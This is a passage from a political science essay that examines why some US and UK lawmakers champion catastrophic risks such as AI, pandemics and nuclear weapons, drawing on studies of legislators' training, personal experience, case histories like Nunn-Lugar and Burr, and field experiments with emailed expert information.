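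Training seems to have even less effect on the positions MPs take. Goodwin compared MPs' votes in 20 divisions on Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 2008, which set the limits of embryo research. Of the 649 MPs who could have voted, 54 had a scientific or medical degree or job. After accounting for party, Goodwin found that these 54 were no more likely to vote than other MPs and voted no differently, even when the parties allowed a free vote. Goodwin suggests that scientists had more influence earlier, when a committee that included several of them scrutinised the draft law and guided other MPs. If so, training affects what MPs pay attention to more than the positions they take, but the voting records can't confirm this.

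Interviews with former MPs seem at first to contradict even that. The historian Ledgerwood studied recorded interviews with 35 people who sat in the Commons between 1959 and 2005. Twenty-six had some technical education or work experience, but those most active on science had none. Tam Dalyell, a Labour MP who wrote a column in *New Scientist* for decades, had switched from mathematics to history at university. Patrick Jenkin, who led a well-known House of Lords inquiry into science and society in 2000, studied classics. Ben Ford knew aviation electronics thoroughly but was uncomfortable with the idea of speaking for Labour on science.

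Ledgerwood's selection of the 35 MPs probably exaggerates the contrast. They came from a keyword search for interviews that mentioned science, whether in the MP's earlier life or in their parliamentary work. An engineer who ignored science in Parliament could still get into the sample by mentioning an apprenticeship, but a classicist who did the same would have had no science to mention, so the untrained MPs in the sample were bound to be unusually interested in it. The interviews do show that MPs can be interested in science without technical training, and they suggest other sources of that interest. Jenkin's father was an industrial chemist and his great-grandfather an engineering professor, and Dalyell went to lectures by famous physicists as a student.

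### Doctors, veterans and bus drivers

The link between past work and bills is stronger in the US House, at least for some jobs. In *Pathways to Congress*, a University of Illinois doctoral dissertation, Francis (2014) followed 677 new representatives through their first two terms between 1989 and 2008. Francis matched nine kinds of earlier career with eleven policy topics, and controlled for party status, ideology, education, the member's total number of bills and, where relevant, the make-up of the district.

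On seven of the eleven topics, new members with a related career introduced more bills than other new members. Medicine had one of the strongest effects. Former doctors, dentists and nurses introduced about three times as many health bills as otherwise similar members, and more than three and a half times as many on Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. The average new member introduced roughly 0.7 health bills in a two-year Congress, so three times that is about two. Only 28 of the members had a medical career, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

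Other careers made no clear difference. The 158 members with military service introduced no more defence bills than the rest. Francis suspects that members without a military record write defence bills to impress voters who support the armed forces, which would hide any effect of service. Former teachers did not introduce significantly more education bills. The dissertation has no category for scientists or engineers, so its closest evidence on technical training is the medical result.

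The effect on cosponsorship was much weaker, with members who had a medical background cosponsoring about 23% more health bills than others. This is the reverse of the British pattern, perhaps because the two chambers have different rules. A representative can introduce as many bills as their office can write. In the Commons, the private members' bills with the best chance of a debate go to MPs drawn at random in a ballot.

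Tom Coburn, an Oklahoma Republican, shows how hard it is to separate training from interest. All six bills he introduced in his first term dealt with health or medicine, while the other new Republicans averaged less than one health bill each. Coburn was a doctor, but he had worked as a manager at an optics company until he got skin cancer, and went to medical school after he recovered. The illness may have given him an interest in medicine that would have led him to introduce health bills even without medical training, and the training may then have made them easier to write. Francis expects both interest and training to matter, since people choose careers partly by what they care about, and the figures cannot separate their effects.

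A background that gives a lawmaker a personal stake in an issue does not always lead to more bills on it. Thirty-six people who served in the House between 2005 and 2012 had once held working-class jobs, such as driving a bus or waiting tables. They were no more likely to introduce a social welfare bill than representatives of the same party from similar districts, and they didn't introduce more of them. Their bills also didn't contain stronger safeguards to make agencies carry them out. A further check, which followed districts as working-class representatives came and went, did find a small increase in bills. These members did, however, vote more liberally than their colleagues.

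Medical training may matter where working-class experience does not because it reduces the work of writing a bill. A doctor knows how hospitals bill for treatment and which drug rules cause trouble, and an office without that knowledge has to acquire it. A former bus driver knows what a low wage is like, which may raise P, but that doesn't make the rules of Social Security any easier to redraft. Conviction can still show up in votes, which take almost no staff time. Crowding may explain part of the difference, since so many members already write bills on wages and pensions that a few more could go unnoticed, but health is crowded too. Party also matters, because 14 of the 36 were Republicans and the two parties disagree about what helps workers.

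On this account, AI risk should resemble medicine more than wages, because the material is difficult and until recently few offices had learned it. But the effect should appear mainly among lawmakers whose training closely matches the risk, not among scientists in general. A machine-learning engineer, for example, has little head start on pandemics. Francis found strong effects where a lawmaker's occupation closely matched the bill, while Myers and Coffé grouped all the sciences together and found a modest effect.

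### How many lawmakers have the training

The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *2024 By the Numbers* (2025) identified 309 scientists, engineers and health professionals among 7,555 US state legislators in September 2024, or 4.09%. More than two thirds of them (211) worked in health, while 72 were scientists and 26 were engineers.

Six months later, after an election, the share had apparently dropped to 3.07%. *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025), from the same research group, gives a total of 231 and calls the decline a warning sign. But the 193 health professionals, 72 scientists and 22 engineers it lists add up to 287, or 3.8% of legislators. By that count, the group shrank by about 7% rather than 25%.

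Whichever total is right, scientists and engineers together number 94, about one legislator in eighty. That is an average of fewer than two per state, and six states had none. The scientists include biologists and public health specialists, so the number who could follow a paper on AI training must be much smaller. States pass most American AI laws, and in nearly every state, legislators without relevant training must do most of the work on these laws.

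Technical training also correlates with party. In 2023, the great majority of health professionals and engineers in state legislatures were Republicans, according to MyJoyOnline. A researcher who compared engineers with other legislators without accounting for party could mistake a Republican view of regulation for an engineer's view.

Congress had nine engineers in January 2025, up from four two decades earlier, according to *Blueprint for Success in Congress* (Guinto, 2025), an article for an engineering trade magazine. Engineers made up 1.7% of members, while 30% of representatives and 51% of senators had a background in law. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat and engineer, argued that more engineers would help Congress anticipate issues such as AI and biotechnology. She also described her work on paid family leave as driven by data and systems, like her engineering projects, which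 suggests that engineers can apply their habits to nontechnical subjects too.

After the 2024 election, the Campaign for Science and Engineering (CaSE), a British lobby group, looked for likely allies among MPs. Its *MPs to Watch* lists 173 MPs with an interest or background in science or research. Only 78 of them, fewer than half, have a relevant higher-education qualification.

One reason for the shortage is that a scientific career is hard to combine with politics. Ledgerwood quotes a former university mathematician who decided he had to leave academia to get into Parliament. Scientists who enter politics have thus often chosen it over research, and may not want to spend their time in politics on science.

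Many lawmakers also have little everyday experience with AI. *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it* (Otterbein, Solender and Kight, 2026) found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who had never or rarely used it. They included Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce. Rosa DeLauro, the senior Democrat on House Appropriations, said she needed a primer. John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat who uses AI "for everything", could not believe that any senator did not use it.

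Chatbot use is a poor proxy for technical training, and it doesn't predict which lawmakers want to act on AI. Pallone called AI a dangerous technology that Congress must rein in, and compared his position to regulating heroin without having tried it. Speaker Mike Johnson, who said in late 2025 that he didn't think he had ever used AI, showed no urgency about regulating it. One Republican senator thought unfamiliarity made colleagues reflexively hostile to AI. If so, a lack of knowledge may sometimes increase alarm.

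### Four members with technical training

Democrats Bill Foster, Ted Lieu and Don Beyer and Republican Jay Obernolte are the members of Congress whose technical education comes up most often in discussions of AI.

| Member | Technical education | Work on AI | Public view of extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster | Doctorate in physics, before politics | Chaired a House task force on AI in finance; co-led a 2025 bill to track exported AI chips | Counts AI among the world's threats; stresses its benefits to science |
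| Obernolte | Engineering degree and a master's in AI, before politics | Led the House AI task force in 2024; co-leads the FRONTIER Act | Plays down fears of a robot takeover; worries more about surveillance |
| Lieu | Computer science degree, before law and politics | Co-chaired the 2024 task force; co-leads the kill switch bill | Signed a 2023 statement calling extinction from AI a global priority |
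| Beyer | Studying for a master's in machine learning since 2022, while in office | Wrote a bill on the transparency of AI models; co-chairs the AI safety caucus | Has put the chance of doom as slight; wants urgent legislation |

All four gave AI sustained attention before the alarm of September 2026, but they agree much less about how dangerous it is.

Lieu is the most openly worried. In January 2023 he wrote in the *New York Times* that, as a congressman who could code, he was freaked out by AI. That May he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026 he was "still freaked out", according to his office's *Lieu criticizes GOP colleagues for lack of strategy on AI* (2026), and said AI had advanced much faster than he had thought possible. But he also wanted to balance safeguards against innovation and the race with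 China.

Obernolte studied AI and ran a video game company before he entered politics. He has often said that people imagine an army of evil robots when they think of AI's dangers, but that he worries more about its power to invade privacy and help governments watch their citizens. His bill with Lori Trahan nevertheless deals with the most advanced models, which shows that a member can work hard on AI risk without expecting catastrophe.

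Foster worked at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory. AAAS's *"Where's the science?" asks Congress's only PhD scientist* (2018) records his complaint that Europe and Asia elect far more scientists and engineers. In Vergano's interview *Bill Foster* (2026), he named AI alongside autocracy as a threat the country must navigate. He also urged young scientists not to be discouraged by AI, because it would speed up discovery "probably beyond what we can imagine". None of the published questions asked about extinction, so little can be inferred from his not mentioning it. He called for a more rational approach to risk, which would weigh the cost of preventing one horrific event against the other good the money could do. That principle could justify a huge effort to prevent an AI catastrophe or almost none, depending on how probable one thinks such a catastrophe is.

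Some of the most drastic proposals come from members with no technical education. Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* (2026) describes the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, neither of whom is a scientist, which would punish violations with up to 20 years in prison.

Training plausibly affects how much attention lawmakers pay to a risk more than how alarmed they are by it. A degree in computing makes the arguments about AI easier to follow, but people far better qualified than any member of Congress reach opposite conclusions about them. Goodwin's scientists likewise knew more about technical subjects than their colleagues but voted the same way as them. Four people are too few to establish a pattern, and party may explain some of the differences among them.

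Causation also ran the other way for Beyer, whose interest in AI policy led him to technical training. According to Nover's *Rep. Don Beyer goes back to school*, he owned car dealerships and served as Virginia's lieutenant governor and as an ambassador before he entered Congress in 2015, and he began the degree at George Mason University in 2022. He enrolled when questions about regulating AI came up, according to The Seattle Times' *A congressman wanted to understand AI*. His interest had earlier roots, since he reads geometry books for fun and sat on the House science committee for eight years.

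The course may still have helped. Rep. Don Beyer's office says that informing his work on AI is part of the reason for it, and someone who can read the research should find the next bill easier to write. His change in tone is harder to attribute to the degree. After about two years of study, he saw vast benefits and a slight chance of doom, according to ARLnow's paraphrase in *Bias, deepfakes and "Skynet"-style risks are among Beyer's AI priorities*. By September 2026 he was leading calls to act before a disaster, as Common Dreams reported in *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* (2026), but by then many colleagues who had never taken a machine learning class were saying much the same.

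The evidence that technical training leads members of Congress to AI risk is much weaker if we exclude those who trained because they were already interested. Of the fourteen members who led the work on AI risk in late 2026, three (Obernolte, Lieu and Beyer) had formal education in computing or AI. If one member of Congress in twenty has such an education, which is a generous assumption, a random group of fourteen would include three or more only about 3% of the time. But Beyer trained because he was already interested, so he shouldn't count. Without him there are two among thirteen, and a random group of thirteen would include at least two about one time in seven.

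## Why do some lawmakers champion risks that win few votes?

Don Beyer became interested in AI before he studied it, so something other than his studies must explain his interest. One possible explanation is personal motivation, a lawmaker's own reason for caring about an issue apart from votes or career. In the illustrative rule, motivation raises P (personal value), while expertise mostly lowers C (cost). A motivated lawmaker who lacks expertise has to rely on staff and outside specialists, but one with expertise and no motivation will probably spend the time on something else.

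### Two senators from Pennsylvania

Burden's *Personal Roots of Representation* begins by comparing Rick Santorum and Arlen Specter, two Republican senators from Pennsylvania with law degrees. Despite these similarities, Santorum had the 15th most conservative voting record in the Senate and Specter the 51st, and they worked on different issues.

In 1993 Specter had pains in his face and neck and asked for a brain scan. His doctors refused at first because he lacked the usual symptoms, but he insisted, and the scan found a two-inch tumour, which turned out to be benign. He returned to the Senate as an advocate of medical screening, and later held some of its first hearings on screening for breast cancer. Santorum had opposed abortion since his first campaign but gave no speech on it in Congress until the debates on late-term abortion in 1996 and 1997. In 1996 his son Gabriel was born five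 months into the pregnancy and died within hours. The parents had twice rejected an abortion.

The dates fit Burden's account, but other things changed too. Late-term abortion had reached the Senate floor, which gave any committed opponent a reason to speak. Specter could hold hearings because he chaired the subcommittee that funded health programmes.

Burden argues that elections leave members room to act on personal motives. Voters choose between candidates, not policies, and only a few dozen of the 435 House seats are competitive. In studies of tobacco regulation, school vouchers, and religion and bioethics, Burden found that personal factors matter more when legislators take the initiative than when they react, and more on specific issues than on general ideology. A senator who writes a bill on laboratory safety meets both conditions. But personal factors mattered more when legislators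 defended the status quo than when they challenged it, and most champions of AI rules or biodefence want to change it.

Votes on stem cell research are another example. Hill, Jordan and Hurley, in *Representation in Congress*, cite observers who thought party positions had little influence on them. Religious or moral beliefs often swayed legislators, as did friends with diseases that the research might cure.

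Burden's theory can't be applied directly to catastrophic risks. It counts expertise as one of the personal sources of legislators' behaviour, so evidence for the theory does not isolate the effect of motivation. Specter's self-interest also came from an experience that most colleagues had not had, whereas a nuclear war would endanger all 535 members of Congress. A wish to survive cannot explain why only a few of them act. Those few must think the disaster more likely, find it easier to imagine, or care more about people they will never meet.

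### What champions gain inside the House

Lawmakers may also champion these risks to advance within the legislature. Wawro (2001), in *Legislative Entrepreneurship in the U.S. House of Representatives*, studied members who learn about a subject, draft bills on it and build coalitions to pass them. Sponsoring bills seems to win members few votes, so Wawro looked for a reward within the House. Between 1975 and 1995, members who did more of this work were more likely to move up to prestigious positions.

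Theriault's (2002) review of Wawro's *Legislative Entrepreneurship in the U.S. House of Representatives* praised the way the book set out the puzzle but found its answer "wanting". One difficulty is that able and energetic members would probably write more bills and win more promotions even if neither caused the other. The hope of promotion also can explain why a member becomes a champion but not why they choose pandemic preparedness, since an ambitious member could earn a reputation for hard work on pensions or fisheries instead.

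### Daughters

To isolate the effect of personal experience, researchers need an experience that lawmakers did not choose. The sex of their children nearly meets that condition, because parents can choose how many children to have but the number of girls is largely random. Members with two daughters should therefore resemble members with two sons in most other ways.

Washington (2008), in *Female Socialization*, found that each additional daughter made members of Congress more likely to vote liberally, especially on reproductive rights. The Wilson Quarterly (2008) reported the scores, out of 100, that the National Organization for Women gave representatives with two children. Those with one daughter scored nine points higher than those with two sons, and those with two daughters scored 18 points higher still.

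The result did not hold in other periods. In *Family Ties?*, Costa, Greenlee and colleagues (2019) studied fathers who served in Congress between 2007 and 2017 and found that, after accounting for party, having a daughter did not predict their votes or cosponsorship on women's issues. The researchers suspected that growing party conflict had made members less free to act on their own experience.

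If that were right, the effect should have been visible in the 1980s, when the parties were less divided. Green, Hyman-Metzger and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting a Natural Experiment*, extended the analysis to the 20 Congresses from 1981 to 2021 and found no effect in the earlier years either. On a voting scale where the average Democrat and Republican were 0.649 apart, each daughter added 0.056 in the four Congresses Washington had studied, but an estimated 0.019 over all 20 (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.049). Even the top of that range is less than 8% of the gap between the parties. The members Washington happened to study showed the pattern throughout their careers, but other members did not.

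Personal experience might still affect which bills members write, since party leaders have less control over that than over how members vote. But the failure to replicate seriously weakens the theory, because no other study of personal experience in Congress described here comes as close to random assignment. The studies of age and military service compare members who also differ in many other ways.

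### Age and low-profile issues

In *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Senior Representation in Congress*, Curry and Haydon (2018) asked whether older members do more for older people. They classified 463 of more than 13,000 bills introduced between 2005 and 2008 as mainly about older people's issues, and divided these by how much the *New York Times* covered each bill's subject.

On high-profile subjects such as Medicare, members with many influential older voters in their districts introduced more bills. A member's own age mattered more on low-profile subjects such as elder abuse and nursing home regulation. Haydon and Curry suggest in *Congress is old. Does it matter?* that voters put little pressure on members over these subjects, and that older members have a closer personal connection to them.

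In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Does Diversity in Congress Translate into Representation?* (2019), Curry said that ten members under 45 would be expected to introduce no low-profile bills on older people's issues, and ten members over 70 would be expected to introduce two to four in total. That is a small number, but few members introduce more than 20 bills on all subjects combined.

An early draft of *Lawmaker Age, Issue Salience, and Descriptive Representation in Congress* (Curry and Haydon, 2015) measured salience roughly, by counting newspaper articles on broad policy areas. This put Social Security among the low-profile subjects, though Curry later gave it as an example of a high-profile one. If the published analysis kept that classification, Social Security may account for some of the apparent effect of age on attention to low-profile subjects.

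### Women, minorities and veterans

Members of Congress also write to government agencies, usually out of public view and without needing permission from party leaders. For *Descriptive and Substantive Representation in Congress*, Lowande, Ritchie and Lauterbach collected 88,519 of these contacts with 15 agencies through freedom of information requests. They recorded whether each member had intervened at least once in a two-year Congress on behalf of women, ethnic minorities or veterans.

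Members were about 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to intervene for a group they belonged to. For women, the difference was about 8 points, from a base of roughly 20%. 31% of veterans intervened for other veterans, compared with 25% of members who had not served.

Districts with many veterans may elect veterans and also send their representatives more requests. Lowande and colleagues therefore compared the two senators in states where only one had served, because both answer to the same voters. The gap there was wider, 60% against 44%, though with only 170 observations the true difference could be anywhere from 1 to 31 points. The differences for all three groups also remained among interventions that no individual constituent had requested.

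Members who had served only in the reserves or the National Guard behaved like members who had never served. Most reservists don't qualify for veterans' benefits, so they have less experience trying to claim them. This supports the idea that such experience matters, though people who choose active service may differ from reservists in other ways. Lowande and colleagues call their analysis descriptive for reasons like this.

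In Francis's study of new House members, veterans introduced no more defence bills than their colleagues. Together, the two results suggest that military service leads members to help other veterans but not necessarily to take up military subjects. A former soldier may be very good at helping a veteran get a late disability payment but have no particular interest in arms control.

### Does the same hold for catastrophic risks?

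Catastrophic risks are low-profile in most years, so Curry and Haydon's result would predict that a lawmaker's attention to them depends more on the lawmaker's own history than on the make-up of the district.

The prediction has a weakness. Lawmakers face little pressure from voters on a quiet issue, but that doesn't give them a reason to care about it, and most quiet issues have no champion. Older members know about nursing homes from their own or their friends' lives, but no member of Congress has lived through a nuclear war or an AI catastrophe. Some have had experiences that partly substitute for this, such as a near miss, an outbreak or a letter containing anthrax.

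Using broad policy areas would also distort the measure of salience. Newspapers cover defence heavily, so a bill on nuclear launch procedures would count as high-profile even if no voter had ever written to a member about it.

The rise in attention to AI in September 2026 makes it possible to test whether Curry and Haydon's pattern holds for catastrophic risks. If it does, voters' opinions should become a better predictor of which members work on AI risk in 2027, while personal history should remain the better predictor for laboratory safety, which has stayed out of the headlines.

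### Nunn and Lugar, 1991

During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, was a young lawyer on the House Armed Services Committee staff and was visiting NATO bases in Europe. Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican, briefed the head of the US Navy on intelligence in the late 1950s. By 1991 Nunn chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee and Lugar had chaired the Foreign Relations Committee. They had also spent several years in a Senate group that observed arms talks with the Soviet Union.

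In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to overthrow the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev. Nunn flew there soon after the coup failed and asked Gorbachev whether he had kept control of the nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said yes, but Nunn was not convinced.

That autumn Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, proposed to let the Pentagon spend $1 billion on aid to the Soviet Union. The United States was just coming out of a recession, and on 5 November a Democrat won a Senate election in Pennsylvania after campaigning on domestic problems. Colleagues did not want to explain to voters why they were sending money to Moscow, and Nunn and Aspin dropped the plan about a week later.

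On 19 November Ashton Carter, a physicist at Harvard, briefed Nunn and Lugar on a study of what could happen to the Soviet arsenal if the country broke up. Two days later Carter repeated the briefing at a breakfast they held for more than a dozen senators. The Senate approved a smaller plan on 25 November by 86 votes to 8. President George H. W. Bush signed it on 12 December, allowing the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons.

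The order of events is better evidence of the senators' motives than what either later said about them. Nunn was already trying to get money for the Soviet Union before the Harvard briefing, so the briefing did not create his interest, though it may have helped him design a plan that colleagues could accept. He also tried again only days after the first attempt proved unpopular. In the illustrative rule, V was probably negative, which makes a high P more plausible. But Nunn had just won re-election unopposed and would not face voters again until 1996, so he could be unpopular for a while with little risk to his seat.

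Lugar kept working on the programme for two decades and often visited the sites where workers were dismantling missiles. He lost his party's primary in 2012 to a challenger who attacked him as too moderate and too distant from Indiana. His work on the programme did not save his seat, though it was not the only reason he lost.

### Burr, 2005–2022

Richard Burr, a North Carolina Republican, had no medical or scientific training and had spent 17 years in sales at a wholesale distributor. In the House he sat on the Energy and Commerce Committee, which handles public health. After the 2001 attacks, he won amendments to strengthen defences against bioterrorism.

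Burr moved to the Senate in January 2005 and became chair of a new subcommittee on bioterrorism and public health preparedness. Its staff director was Robert Kadlec, a doctor and Air Force officer who had worked on biological weapons for years. In October 2005, with bird flu in the news, Burr introduced a bill to create an agency that would develop vaccines and treatments. Critics objected to the secrecy the bill would have allowed the agency. Burr introduced a revised bill in July 2006 and worked with Edward Kennedy to pass it. It became the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act in December.

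Burr's motive is harder to identify than Specter's. He had the right subcommittee and an expert to draft the bill, and his state has a large drug and biotechnology industry. These could explain the 2006 law even if he had no unusual conviction. *Bill Sponsorship in Congress*, a thesis on why members introduce the bills they do, found that personality influences whether members specialise in their committee's subjects. Burr's specialisation could therefore reflect his temperament as much as a fear of pandemics.

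His later work is better evidence. He helped renew the law in 2013 and 2019, when few voters were thinking about pandemics, and wrote the PREVENT Pandemics Act with Patty Murray in 2022. He had announced in 2016 that his campaign that year would be his last, so he could not have done the 2019 and 2022 work to keep his seat. It may have helped his next career, because he joined a law firm's health policy practice after leaving the Senate.

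### Markey, 1979–2023

Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, was a lawyer and state legislator before he entered the House in 1976. In 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he tried to pause construction of new reactors. He then criticized nuclear exports that could help other countries build weapons.

Local opinion explains Markey's initial interest in the nuclear freeze better than a committee seat does. He did not sit on the committees for foreign affairs or the armed forces, and although his seat was safe, the freeze was popular with the voters he represented. When he took up the proposal in 1982, it was about two years old. Randall Forsberg, an arms analyst who worked near Boston, had written its founding text, and voters in western Massachusetts had already backed it in local ballots.

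Ed Markey continued this work after the nuclear freeze movement faded, which popularity cannot explain. In 2016 he and Ted Lieu introduced a bill to stop a president from launching a first nuclear strike unless Congress had declared war. In April 2023 he led the Senate version of the bill on AI and nuclear launch that Lieu and Don Beyer sponsored in the House. That July he and Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, introduced two bills on AI and biosecurity. One would have required the government to assess whether AI could help people create dangerous pathogens, and the other to plan for such threats to public health. None of the three 2023 bills became law in that Congress.

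| Champion | Relevant experience before Congress | Committee position at the first major bill | Electoral safety | Expert contact before that bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nunn (1991) | Defence committee staff | Chair, Armed Services | Unopposed in 1990 | Ashton Carter and other arms specialists |
| Lugar (1991) | Naval intelligence briefer | Member and former chair, Foreign Relations | Won about 68% in 1988 | Carter's briefing |
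| Burr (2005) | None | Chair, bioterrorism subcommittee | Won about 52% in 2004; next election in 2010 | Robert Kadlec, on his staff |
| Markey (1982) | None | No foreign affairs or defence seat | Safe seat | Freeze campaigners, Forsberg's proposal |

All four had some protection from voters when they acted, and all had contact with specialists. Both conditions are common in Congress. Most House seats are safe, two thirds of senators are not up for election in any given election year, and specialists will brief almost any office that asks.

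### Lawmakers who work on several risks

Markey has worked on all three risks. Kennedy led the freeze resolution in the Senate and the early laws on bioterrorism. Beyer and Lieu have worked on AI and nuclear weapons. In 1996 Nunn and Lugar joined Senator Pete Domenici on a law that paid to train American emergency workers for nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. After leaving the Senate, Nunn played the president in a 2001 exercise that simulated a smallpox attack and co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on nuclear and biological dangers.

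A general concern about catastrophe would explain this overlap better than technical knowledge does, because knowing how missiles work is little help with viruses. But some overlap would occur even without that concern, because busy legislators work on many subjects. If each of the 100 senators worked on a fifth of all issues, chosen independently at random, about four would work on both nuclear weapons and biosecurity. Kennedy worked on so many issues that his presence on both lists is weak evidence of a special interest in catastrophes.

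The subjects also overlap. A lawmaker can address two risks with one bill about AI and nuclear launch. Officials often group nuclear, biological and chemical weapons together, so a senator on a defence committee may encounter all three in the same hearing. Stronger evidence of a general concern about these risks would be a lawmaker who works on separate bills about different risks, under different committees, more often than their total number of bills would predict. Markey comes closest, though he too is a prolific legislator.

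### Why champions' stories are weak evidence

People remember Nunn, Lugar and Burr because their bills passed. A senator who was equally worried in 1991 but couldn't find cosponsors would not appear in the history of the Nunn-Lugar programme. If we study only successful champions, we will therefore find factors that help bills pass, even if those factors have nothing to do with why lawmakers care about a risk.

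Military service shows how studying only successful champions could mislead. *Veteran lawmakers are more effective and bipartisan, study finds* (Dolan, 2025) summarises Joseph Amoroso's analysis of the House from 1995 to 2021. About 25% of veterans had at least one major bill become law, compared with 12% of other members. If the same was true of the Senate, veterans would be overrepresented among successful champions of any cause. Nunn and Lugar had both served, but so had roughly two thirds of senators in 1991. Two senators picked at random would both have been veterans about 44% of the time.

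Lawmakers' own accounts can be unreliable, because a politician who wrote a bill to please a local company has good reason to remember a moral awakening instead. Personal stories are also useful in politics. Specter joked about losing his hair to chemotherapy when he introduced a bill on therapeutic cloning, and Burden notes that Specter's first-hand experience brought attention and credibility. Nunn has often told the story of his 1962 trip. The trip may well have shaped him, but other young officials were also frightened that October and never wrote a bill about nuclear weapons.

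Letters, diaries and staff memos written before a bill are better evidence of a lawmaker's priorities than speeches given after it passed. Choices that required a sacrifice from the lawmaker are also better evidence. Nunn's second attempt in November 1991 and Burr's work after he had ruled out another election show their priorities more clearly than any interview could.

### Comparing champions with similar colleagues

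Burden's comparison of Santorum and Specter is a model because it holds party and state constant. Researchers can do the same for Lugar and Burr by comparing each with a senator from his own party and state.

Indiana's other senator in 1991, Dan Coats, was also a Republican and a veteran. Unlike Lugar, he sat on the Armed Services Committee, a more useful seat for a bill about defence money, but Lugar led the work. State, party, military service and a seat on Armed Services therefore cannot explain why Lugar took the lead and Coats did not. Lugar's years on the Foreign Relations Committee and at the arms talks could explain it, and so could conviction.

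North Carolina's senators in 2005 were both Republicans, but Burr championed pandemic preparedness and Elizabeth Dole did not. Dole had run the American Red Cross for most of the 1990s and had far more experience than Burr with disasters and the blood supply. The state's drug industry can't explain the difference, since both senators represented the state, but Burr's role as a subcommittee chair can.

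A researcher could compare Markey with the nine other Democrats who represented Massachusetts in the House in early 1982. They heard from the same nuclear freeze movement and often from the same campaigners. The researcher could count each member's nuclear bills before the freeze campaign, during it and after 1985, when local pressure had eased. If Markey was already more active than the others before 1982, the movement is unlikely to have created his interest.

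A proper study would need many more pairs, chosen without knowing who succeeded. The researcher would start with all members who had similar seats, districts, training and access to experts, and record their personal experiences from sources that predate their bills. The researcher would then count failed bills, letters to agencies and hearings as well as laws. The senators at the breakfast of 21 November 1991 are one possible group, since all heard the same warning and few made the issue a long-term cause. But they chose to attend, so the group probably leaves out the senators who cared least.

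Chance played a larger part in which senators were exposed to the 2001 anthrax letters. Tom Daschle's staff received one in the Hart building, where half the Senate had offices, while the other senators worked in two other buildings. Senators choose their offices mainly in order of seniority, and nobody chose one in 2001 because of an interest in bioterrorism. If a personal brush with danger makes legislators champion an issue, senators in Hart should have written more biosecurity bills over the following years than equally senior colleagues elsewhere, after allowing for the bills both groups had written before. The difference might be small, because the attack frightened the whole Senate and investigators found spores in other buildings too.

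## Does expert information change what lawmakers do?

Nunn, Lugar, Burr and Markey all had contact with specialists before their first major bills, but specialists also brief many lawmakers who never take up the issue. The best evidence on the effect of expert information itself therefore comes from field experiments. Researchers have run about twenty since 2015, mostly on US state legislators, but none tested information about a catastrophic risk.

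The trials measure very different outcomes. An office may open an email and click on a link, which takes seconds. A legislator may support a bill that a colleague has already written. Or a legislator may make the issue a lasting priority and still be writing bills and pressing agencies years later. Only the last would make someone a champion, and the first two are weak evidence that it will happen.

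### Clicks

The trial closest to AI risk took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices, nearly all of them. Each office got one of six messages at random, all inviting the legislator to a webinar. Two messages told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Two gave expert information with a fact sheet. The two control messages only described the think tank and linked to its website. One message of each type was about economic and technological competition, and the other was about ethics and social effects.

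Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended the webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control and stories raised it by 34%, too small a difference to show that stories work better. The ethical and economic versions did equally well. Schiff and Schiff report that this held in both parties. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (2026) examined party differences further with a survey of 129 state legislators.

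These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices respond to a plain email. If 20 in every 1,000 did, expert information would add about 6 offices and a story would add about 7. If 100 did, the gains would be 28 and 34. Part of the increase may come from what the email linked to, since a fact sheet on AI is more useful to an aide than a think tank's home page.

Offices in well-staffed, full-time legislatures engaged much more than those in part-time ones. Offices in states that had not yet passed AI laws also engaged much more than those in states that had. Schiff and Schiff could not assign these features at random, so the gaps may reflect other differences between states. If offices did engage more because the topic was new, the same emails would probably do worse now that state AI laws are common. The emails were about competition and ethics, so the trial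 can't show whether one about extinction would attract more clicks because it is alarming or fewer because it sounds far-fetched.

Many legislators never open the emails researchers send them. COMPASS's *Which state policymakers are reading your science communication emails, really?* describes five science emails that a research team sent in the summer of 2020 to about 3,000 state legislators who worked on health and family issues. Although the team had begun the work in response to requests for research on the pandemic, 46% of the legislators opened none of the emails, and only 19% always opened them quickly. The team did not randomly vary the content, so the figures show how many people an email can reach but not what makes them read it.

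Stories had less favourable results in other trials. Researchers at Penn State ran five trials on substance use, each with between 5,946 and 11,212 emails to state and federal policymakers. More recipients clicked on the fact sheet when senders described their own experience of substance use or their reasons for studying it. Telling someone else's story did not help, and in some trials recipients opened, clicked and replied less.

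The Penn State and AI trials made different comparisons, which may explain why Robert Williams's story succeeded in the AI trial even though he did not send the email. Schiff and Schiff compared a story with a bare description of a think tank, while the Penn State team compared a fact sheet with a story to the same fact sheet without one. A story can work better than a bare description and still make a fact sheet less effective. *Email outreach attracts the US policymakers' attention to climate change* (2025) also found, in four trials, that a plain control message drew more clicks on the fact sheet than messages using advocacy tactics.

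A story can get attention and still reduce support for a policy. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that narratives could undermine state legislators' support for early childcare policies. Jacob Coxon's post about leaving Anthropic was an insider's first-person account, the kind of story that worked best in the Penn State trials, but Congress was also reacting to a string of AI incidents.

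The Penn State team chose recipients it called "legislative champions", whose statements or bills already showed an interest in substance use. Its results therefore show how to get the attention of lawmakers who already care about a subject. They offer little evidence on how to interest other lawmakers, which is the harder problem for catastrophic risks.

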